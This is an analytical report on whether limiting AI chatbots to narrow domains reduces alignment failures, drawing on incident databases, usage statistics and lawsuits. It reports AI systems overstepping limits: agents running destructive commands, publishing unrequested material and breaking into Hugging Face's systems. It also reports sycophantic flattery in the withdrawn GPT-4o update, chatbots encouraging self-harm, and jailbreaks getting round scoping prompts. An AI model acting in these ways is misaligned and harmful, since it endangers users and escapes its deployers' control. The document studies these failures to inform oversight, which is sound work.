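# Does narrowing an AI product's domain reduce alignment failures?

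## What narrowing a product means and how its failures are counted

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of human writing, that writes text in reply to requests. The same model can draft a contract, debug code, explain a tax form or talk someone through a divorce. Most companies that want a chatbot need only a small part of this. A courier wants customers to find their parcels, and a clinic may want a program that guides patients through an anxiety exercise. Each takes a general model, often one that another firm built, and offers it for a single subject or task. The company offering the product is its deployer, and the subjects or tasks the deployer wants it to handle are its domain.

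Deployers tend to expect a narrow product to misbehave less than an open-ended chatbot such as ChatGPT. A bot that discusses only parcels, for example, should never get far enough into a conversation about medication to give bad advice. But narrow products usually have far fewer users, and failures that nobody notices don't appear in the public record, so a lack of reported failures may not mean that a product fails less.

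### How a general model becomes a narrow product

Scoping is any method that makes a model accept requests inside the domain and refuse the rest. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, give it a formal definition. Let Q be the set of all possible requests, D the part of Q that belongs to the domain, R the set of ordinary replies and ⊥ a refusal. A scoped model is then a function f such that

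f(q) is in R if q is in D, and f(q) = ⊥ if q is not in D.

A scoped model has to refuse nearly all possible requests, whereas ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse only a small class of dangerous ones. The formula also puts no condition on what an in-domain reply contains, so a parcel bot that invents a delivery date still satisfies it. Yunis and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement that the quality of in-domain replies should not drop.

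The easiest way to scope a model is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the deployer that the model reads before the user's message. In Yunis and colleagues' experiments, the prompt names the permitted task and gives the model a fixed sentence for refusing anything else. Filters are separate programs. One classifies each request as relevant or not before the model answers, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For scoping, these examples pair in-domain requests with good answers and other requests with refusals.

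Retrieval changes the material the model works from without changing the model itself. Software searches a collection that the deployer has approved, such as the courier's terms of carriage, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Finally, a deployer can restrict the bot's tools and data, so that it can look up a tracking number but cannot issue a refund or open another customer's file. A user might still persuade the bot to promise a refund, but without access to the refund system it cannot pay one.

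All these methods leave most of the underlying model's general abilities in place. Capability spillover occurs when those abilities remain usable through a product meant for one task. Yunis and colleagues mention shopping bots that give coding advice, and they call system prompts and relevance filters brittle and easy to circumvent. Users can circumvent them with a jailbreak, a request worded to make a model do what its rules forbid, though an ordinary off-topic question is sometimes enough.

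### Three kinds of failure

An in-domain failure is a false, harmful or forbidden response to a request that the deployer wanted the product to handle, such as a parcel bot telling a customer that her package is insured when it is not. An out-of-domain answer is a substantive reply to a request that the product should have refused. If the parcel bot writes a customer's history essay, the essay may be excellent and harm nobody, but it still departs from the deployer's intention, and the next off-topic answer might concern a drug dose. A bot that can act may also take a harmful action in pursuit of a permitted task, such as closing complaints without resolving them when told to clear a backlog.

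Scoping directly addresses only the history essay. Refusing every off-topic request would not prevent the false insurance claim or the closed complaints. Retrieval might prevent the false claim, and tighter permissions might prevent the closures, so "narrowing" can reduce one kind of failure without affecting another.

An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what the developer, deployer or user intended, as distinct from a plain lack of ability. If a bot misreads a badly scanned label, it lacks ability, but if it has the right delivery date and gives a more welcome one, that is an alignment failure, which a more capable model will not necessarily fix. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a California chatbot bill, similarly distinguishes hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods, from sycophancy, a bias towards whatever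 the user already believes or wants. Sycophancy arises when developers use human feedback to train a model to be helpful. The committee notes that hallucinations can also result from evaluation procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so a hallucination can reflect what training rewarded as well as a lack of ability.

Incident records blur the distinction between alignment failures and other failures because they mostly describe outcomes. A news story might establish that a customer relied on a refund rule that a chatbot made up or got from a faulty document. To find out why the bot stated the rule, an investigator would need the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the full conversation, and would want to repeat the request with different wording. Without this evidence, a faulty document, a weak model and a sycophantic model all produce the same entry.

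### What a count of reports depends on

For any product, over any period,

public reports = exposure × failure rate × discovery rate.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, such as the number of conversations. The failure rate is the share of those conversations that contain a failure, and the discovery rate is the share of failures that someone notices, records and makes public. The equation holds by definition, as long as each failure is counted once, however many articles appear about it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a raw count from an AI incident database mixes the tendency to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use. They list treating missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with such counts.

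The invented example below shows how poorly the count of failures can reflect the failure rate. Both products fail equally often, and the public learns of the same share of each product's failures.

| Invented figures | Open chatbot | Narrow bot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Discovery rate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
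| Expected public reports | 20 | 0.2 |

If reports arrive independently, a narrow bot that fails as often as the open chatbot has a chance of e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of drawing no reports. A bot that never fails is certain to draw none. Someone who gave these two possibilities even odds should therefore move only to about 55 to 45 in favor of "it never fails" after seeing a clean record, so the record tells them little. The narrow bot would have to fail in one conversation in ten to draw as many reports as the open one.

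Real figures can diverge in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that people in the United States sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of bad responses thus fell from about 60% to a third. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that draws on news reports, rose from two to twelve. Someone who looked only at the archive could have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation.

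These estimates are rough. They extend OpenAI's published figures to every other chatbot, and the researchers' uncertainty model assigned only a 59% probability to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. The twelve entries include safety tests and general warnings as well as individual cases. Still, two entries for 2.4 million bad responses is a discovery rate of about one in 1.2 million, which suggests the invented rate of 1 in 50,000 is too high for failures of this sort.

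### How many clean conversations are enough

A deployer has a better source than the news, namely its own conversation logs. Suppose its staff draw n conversations at random, check every one and find no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

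When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that a narrow bot fails less than once in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 clean conversations, and showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The rule assumes a random sample and a checker who recognises every failure. If the checker misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. In the invented example, only one failure in 50,000 is publicly reported, so the narrow bot's 10 million conversations provide about as much information as 200 carefully read ones. Even with no public reports of failure, the bot's failure rate could be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, fifteen times the open chatbot's rate.

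### Fewer failures, or fewer found

A narrow product may have fewer recorded incidents than an open chatbot because it fails less often per use, because fewer people use it, or because its users rarely publicise its failures. More than one of these can be true. Discovery rates may well be low for many narrow products, since a customer given a wrong delivery date complains to the courier, if to anyone, and a refund ends the matter. Out-of-domain answers may well come to light more often than false in-domain ones, because people are more likely to share a screenshot of a parcel bot writing poetry than one of a wrong delivery date.

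The clearest way to separate the two explanations is to send the same requests to the narrow product and its underlying general model, and have the same people grade every reply. This removes differences in exposure and discovery. Random audits of both products' logs are almost as good, and they use real requests. If a company narrows a product after launch and publishes usage figures for both periods, the periods can also be compared. Without usage figures, even a large number of recorded incidents cannot settle the question.

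A matched test and an audit can give different results and both be correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 conversations with an open chatbot concerns suicidal thoughts, against 1 in 10,000 with a parcel bot. Even if the parcel bot answers each distressed person exactly as the open chatbot would, it will mishandle fewer of these conversations per thousand. An audit will therefore find a lower failure rate, while a matched test will find no difference. The deployer's risk does fall, but only because of who uses the bot and what they ask, so a distressed customer is no better protected.

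### Legal exemptions for narrow products

Legislators already give narrow products lighter treatment. The European Union's AI Act puts its heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, and a system can qualify if it "is intended to perform a narrow procedural task". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's text of the Act with the July 2026 amendments, still contains this wording. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. A provider that claims it must document its reasoning and register the system, a duty that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplified but kept. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, regulates companion chatbots,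 meaning bots capable of meeting a user's social needs. As enacted in October 2025, it excludes a bot "used only for customer service". LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records that a law on toys amended the section containing this exclusion in September 2026.

The two laws define narrowness differently. The law firm ZwillGen observes that the AI Act's application depends on a system's intended purpose, while SB 243's depends on what a chatbot is capable of, so SB 243 probably covers most general-purpose models. SB 243's exclusion for customer-service bots, however, depends on purpose. The 2025 text sets a stricter condition for video-game bots, excluding them only if they "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and cannot keep up a conversation unrelated to the game. A customer-service bot built on a general model might well fail that condition because of capability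 spillover, but the condition doesn't apply to customer-service bots.

Both exemptions also affect which failures become known. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so a system that avoids the high-risk label is also exempt from that duty. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots in California must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. A new child-safety law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators that admit children to provide a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The law uses the definition of a companion chatbot from the section that SB 243 created, so operators of bots outside that definition have no such obligation. Large companies' customer-service bots got their own rules in 2026, but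 the duties listed in Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in* concern disclosure and access to human staff, not incident reporting. As these reporting duties take effect, the gap in known incidents between open and narrow products could widen even if neither fails more or less often.

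## What public incident databases can show

Four public collections of AI failures provide evidence that narrow products fail, and of how they fail, but cannot show whether they fail more or less often than open-ended ones. None of the four records how much people use each product or publishes a breakdown by breadth of domain. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gather news reports about AI of every kind. RealHarm contains conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved, and the Agent Incident Registry covers AI systems that act through tools.

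### Two collections built from news reports

The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in reports, mostly news articles. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in it, drawn from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of those submissions. Most contributors come across an article and submit it, and human editors then decide what counts as a separate incident. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, said in Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

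The database's contents also depend on what its editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

Chatbots make up a small part of the database. Between February and July 2026, the editors placed 20 of 257 new entries in their groups for chatbot harms. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April groups customer-support failures with self-harm and emotional dependence on AI companions, so the group totals don't distinguish narrow products from open-ended ones. At least eight of the eleven chatbot entries from May to July concern ChatGPT or its underlying models. But ChatGPT received 60% to 75% of web traffic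 to the main generative AI platforms in 2024 and 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so it would probably account for most of these entries even if every chatbot failed at the same rate.

A tracker published by MIT uses a language model to reclassify the database's incidents, including by the AI system's primary purpose. The most common purpose is generating deepfake video. Primary purpose is the closest the database comes to a label for domain, but it doesn't show whether a system was limited to that purpose. The tracker also has no usage figures.

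The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. They also label each event with details such as type of harm, severity and country. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can add a second entry.

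Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, about ten times the number of entries in the AI Incident Database. The two probably draw on many of the same sources, so much of this gap must come from differences in method. Researchers can filter the monitor for chatbots, but this doesn't separate narrow products, such as a courier's parcel bot, from general ones, such as ChatGPT.

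### Six filters between a failure and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass before it appears in a database. Suppose a parcel bot tells a customer that her package will arrive on Tuesday, but the courier's system lists it for Thursday.

- Detection: she has to notice the error, which she can do only when Tuesday passes.
- Attribution: she has to recognise it as the chatbot's failure, though she may well blame the driver.
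- Recording: a record has to survive, but she closed the chat window and kept no copy.
- Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. She complains to the courier, which has little reason to tell anyone else.
- Capture: the database has to pick up a report, and no journalist has written one.
- Scope: the case has to fit the database's definition. The OECD's covers harm to health, property, communities, the environment, critical infrastructure and legal rights, so a parcel two days late probably falls outside it.

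An insult from the same bot would pass the first two filters at once. As an example of a case that passes easily, Mengesha and colleagues describe a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and prompts a statement from the company. Acute, novel and plainly AI-related harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to enter the databases. Slow or diffuse harms are much less likely to be included, especially where an organisation has reasons not to disclose them.

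A failure must pass all six filters to reach the database, so the probabilities of passing each one multiply. If a failure has an even chance at each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones, it reaches the database one time in 64. If the chance is one in ten, it reaches the database one time in a million. A fivefold difference at each filter therefore becomes a more than 15,000-fold difference in the discovery rate.

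Among narrow products, a customer-service bot that says something absurd in public can attract more attention than its small number of users would suggest, while tools that only a company's employees use are barely visible. A raw count of incidents could therefore make narrow products look either safer or more dangerous than they are.

Estimates of missing incidents based on the overlap between databases tend to be too low. The method resembles how ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. If two databases contain a and b incidents, share m of them, and collected their cases independently, the total number of incidents is roughly a × b / m. But databases that follow the same news tend to find the same prominent cases, which makes m too large and the estimate too small. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) rejects this kind of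 inference for its own collection because its sources overlap and were not sampled at random.

### One harm, counted six ways

In Mengesha and colleagues' case study of chatbots and self-harm, the rise from two to twelve entries depends heavily on the counting rule. They also searched the OECD's monitor, and a language model estimated how many instances of harm each AI Incident Database entry covered.

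| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database: entries about one person's case | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AI Incident Database: estimated instances of harm | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10-fold |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
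| Estimate from usage data: bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Two of the twelve entries from 2025 account for nearly all the estimated instances in the AI Incident Database. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other is based on an assessment of chatbot personas on several platforms that appeared designed to promote harms including suicide. Both entries are composites rather than records of single events. In a comparison of narrow and open-ended products, one such entry for either type would outweigh all the individual cases for the other.

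The counts are also small. There were two cases in one year and six in the next, so a few more articles or one more diligent contributor could change the trend. Mengesha and colleagues treat database entries only as a lower bound on harm. For failures this private, they recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the chatbots.

Companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, which allows a direct check on the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's monthly collision counts with the database's self-driving incidents. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199. The paper also uses each record to assign every month to one of six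 phases, ranging from no known incidents to persistent, uncontrolled harm. The two records agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. The paper counts 85 months in a period that contains 74, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but an error of that size would hardly make such a weak match strong.

Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage reports to calculate a rate. Recorded incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell, though the decline was not statistically significant. They know of no other area of AI that has both mandatory reports like those for collisions and a measure of exposure. The equivalent for chatbots would be a complete list of each product's failures and a count of its conversations.

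### RealHarm's 68 conversations

News stories often include little of what a chatbot wrote. To examine the conversations themselves, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, reviewed over 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites for *RealHarm* (2025). They kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved and all or much of the text was public. They considered only harm to the deployer, such as bad publicity or legal liability.

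They attributed the failures in 52 of the 68 conversations (76%) to flaws in the model, 10 (15%) to intentional abuse by users and 6 (9%) to technical flaws. Misinformation was the most common hazard, at more than a third of incidents. Most of the recorded failures did not depend on a user trying to break the chatbot, so protection against jailbreaks alone would not have prevented them. However, the label "model flaw" does not distinguish alignment failures from a lack of ability.

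Deployers changed nothing in 69% of the incidents, patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%, or eight cases. A narrow domain does not rule out a public failure. Le Jeune and colleagues name six systems as examples of severe damage to a deployer's reputation, and three of them had a narrow domain: the chatbots of the courier DPD and a Chevrolet dealership, and Tessa, a bot for people at risk of eating disorders. The other three were Microsoft's Tay, the Korean companion chatbot Luda and Google's AI Overviews.

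Even if the shutdown figure were broken down by product, it would be hard to use for comparing narrow products with broad ones. A courier company can switch off its chatbot and keep delivering parcels, but a company whose product is the chatbot has a strong reason to repair it. More shutdowns among narrow products might show only that their owners could do without them.

RealHarm includes both general-purpose and domain-specific systems and briefly describes the system in each conversation, so it should be possible to sort the conversations by type of system. Le Jeune and colleagues do not say how many of the 68 involve each type, and there appears to be no published count. Such a count would cover only failures whose text became public, which are a small and unusual selection.

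The conversations are more useful as test material. Le Jeune and colleagues ran them through ten moderation systems, programs meant to flag harmful content. OpenAI's caught 8 of the 68. GPT-4o, a general language model, caught 61 when given a list of hazards to look for. They suggest that one reason for the poor results is that generic filters lack a company's own rules, such as which promises its chatbot may make. An off-the-shelf filter may therefore give a narrow bot little protection against failures within its domain.

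### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues' registry covers AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools or with delegated authority. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the existing incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

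The registry distinguishes realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. The share rises with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The table groups the same 336 records by how they came to light. "Field events" combines actual or attempted attacks outside a test with failures that had no attacker. "Research findings" combines weaknesses researchers reported to vendors with researchers' own demonstrations.

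| Level of autonomy | All records with harm | Field events with harm | Research findings with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval to act | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most field events involve harm and research findings almost never do. Assistants have a low overall share of records involving harm because 76 of their 83 records are research findings, compared with 26 of 59 for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of records, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, which do not rise steadily with autonomy. Some of the groups are tiny, so these figures are rough too. The registry has neither usage figures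 nor matched pairs of systems, and its authors conclude that it cannot show an effect of autonomy.

A single prolific publisher can also change the totals. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the overall share of records involving realised harm from 24% to 31%.

Autonomy would be a poor proxy for breadth, because a fully autonomous agent may have one narrow job, while an assistant that waits for instructions may answer questions about anything. The registry also labels where each incident occurred, with categories such as "consumer chatbot" and "enterprise assistant", but the paper gives no harm shares for these. Even the "enterprise assistant" label would not identify narrow products, since an assistant that serves a single company may still search all of that company's email.

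Deployers can use the registry to decide what to test. It contains 92 records of failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused harm. In some, agents ran destructive commands or published material nobody had asked them to publish. Kumar and colleagues compared these records with InjecAgent, a security test whose 1,054 cases all involve instructions planted by an attacker. A company that relied on such a test for its narrow agent would not learn how the agent fails when nobody is attacking it.

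### Failures that stay inside companies

These databases cannot include incidents that companies keep private, such as settled complaints, errors that staff found in conversation logs and quietly fixed, and most failures of tools built for employees. Internal failures do occasionally become public, and the AI Incident Database has an entry on an agent inside Meta whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. Kumar and colleagues note that people also seldom report controls that worked, so a bot that correctly refuses a thousand off-topic requests does not appear in the databases.

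Companies rarely supply the missing information themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to the risk disclosures that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For half the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases.

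Companies that only deployed an AI system had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supplied one. Many narrow products come from firms that build on someone else's model, so the low figure for deployers suggests that filings are an especially poor source of information about these products. The figure does not prove that deployers hide failures, because filings exist to inform investors and a chatbot's mistakes may be financially trivial to a large retailer or courier. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that some deployers may also cover AI under general warnings about defective products.

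Incident-reporting laws would add little to public databases. Under the EU's AI Act, reports go to authorities, not to the public, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. The Act's reporting duties cover only high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law on frontier AI and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 don't require public disclosure either, and they cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches or loss of control at a handful of leading developers.

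Even a serious event can fall below these thresholds. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

Pressure for more disclosure grew in the autumn of 2026. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a White House task force that told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for doing so. Three federal agencies published practices in October, but these were voluntary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

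Most of these efforts concern the developers of the most advanced models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers agents and openly available models, which many businesses now use. The frontier laws would not require a courier company to report that its parcel bot had been misstating the refund rules for a month, and such a bot would not normally count as high-risk in the EU.

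## Open-ended chat and two products narrowed after launch

Someone who starts using ChatGPT for homework may be telling it about their despair a few months later, while a courier's customer just asks its chatbot about a parcel. The public record of open-ended chat therefore contains failures that narrow products seldom show, apart from bots built for therapy or companionship. In long emotional conversations, chatbots have flattered users, supported their delusions and, according to several lawsuits, encouraged self-harm.

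Two companies each restricted an open-ended chatbot after such failures. Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat conversations in 2023, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025. Neither company limited its bot to a set of subjects, so these restrictions are narrowing only in a loose sense. But they allow a comparison of the same product before and after a restriction, which incident databases do not.

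### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They say that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it became his "closest confidant" over months and thousands of interactions (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them (a second Fortune article, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

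Both sides could be describing the same log accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times over thousands of messages and still give a dangerous reply. OpenAI's figure can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how many messages called for such a referral.

In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In an earlier memorandum, some of their lawyers blame design choices, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery and constant availability.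 None of these depends on the subject of conversation, so a parcel company's chatbot could have them all, though few people would confide in it.

The litigation has since spread beyond those twelve cases. In December 2025, the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued over a murder-suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified a man's "paranoid delusions" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a related case (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). In September, thirty people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Families of seven victims had already sued OpenAI in April for not alerting the police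 to the alleged shooter.

Thirteen more complaints followed in two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of failures, since thirty complaints concern one shooting and eight largely repeat one another. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families in San Francisco were still waiting at the start of December 2026 to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible.

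### How many users are in distress

Lawsuits cannot show how common such conversations are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides estimates, along with measurements of a new version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The table gives the main figures.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or thoughts | Emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
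|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Desired responses on hard test cases, earlier and new GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

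According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At that scale, the 0.15% of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent amount to more than a million people a week, and the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania amount to about 490,000. A narrow bot with 10,000 weekly users and the same mix of people would have about 15 users in the first group and 7 in the second.

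These percentages describe users' messages and don't measure how often the chatbot answers badly. They are also hard to measure. If 5 in every 10,000 messages concern suicide and a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, it will raise about ten false alarms for every five real cases, so the measured figure could be three times the true one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods change.

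The evidence that responses improved is stronger than the evidence for how much they improved. The post gives no starting rate for real use, so a 65% fall could leave many bad responses or very few. Clinicians found smaller improvements than OpenAI's automated tests did, though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, not the earlier GPT-5. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, three kinds of measurement all showed improvement, and OpenAI achieved it without restricting what people could discuss. It retrained the model and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. A deployer that wants fewer failures has alternatives to narrowing, and a narrow bot on an older model could well handle a distressed customer worse than the current ChatGPT does.

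### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days users were posting screenshots of the model praising absurd business plans and applauding people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

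ChatGPT's use can't have changed much in three days, so the burst of reports must have come because the model failed more often, people found more of its failures, or both. OpenAI confirmed that the model's behaviour had got worse. The early screenshots probably also led other people to look for more examples. In a bot with a few hundred conversations a day, the same change might have gone unreported for months.

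Limiting the subjects of conversation would not have removed the flattery either, because a shopping assistant can praise a customer's terrible choice and a tax bot can approve a doubtful deduction without leaving their domains.

The update only partly explains the lawsuits. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, and the plaintiffs' lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* that the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o, not just from those few days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states that sued in October cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

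### Ordinary failures in 100,000 conversations

Most failures in open-ended chat are much less dramatic. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 English conversations drawn at random from WildChat, a collection of about a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details. Before sampling, Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and chats that WildChat's own labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, so their results cover little of what happens when people try to jailbreak a chatbot.

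AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of these tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

It found some failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. In 79% of these the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12% the user reacted, for instance by correcting the chatbot, and in 9% the user reacted to only some of the problems. Typical invisible failures were confident wrong answers and plausible replies to questions the user hadn't asked. Most of these are failures of quality, and the labels don't separate a lack of ability from an alignment failure.

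GPT-5.4 repeated the second stage on 10,000 conversations and agreed with Opus on 94% of the failure labels, compared with 86% when both models read the conversations directly. But in the second stage both models used the same report of tags, so an error in the report would affect both models' labels. Potts and Sudhof reviewed conversations by hand when they designed the categories, but did not publish a check of the final labels against human judgments.

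The word "invisible" also covers different situations. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message and so couldn't complain in a later one. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. In the most common pattern, users left without getting what they needed, and some of them may have noticed the failure.

To see whether newer models do better, Potts and Sudhof had four models from 2025 and 2026 answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The new rate should be compared with 41.7% rather than 63%, because the 63% includes longer conversations. But if 41.7% of all single-message conversations contained a failure, 98% of the longer ones would have to contain one to bring the total to 63%. Either the standard is so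 strict that hardly any long conversation passes, or the two samples are not quite comparable.

Another reason the size of the improvement is uncertain is that Opus may miss more of the newer models' errors. Potts and Sudhof suggest that Opus can spot the old models' errors reliably because it is much more capable than those models. It has no such advantage over the newer models, one of which is Opus itself. The rerun also left out long conversations, where, according to the lawsuits, the harm occurred.

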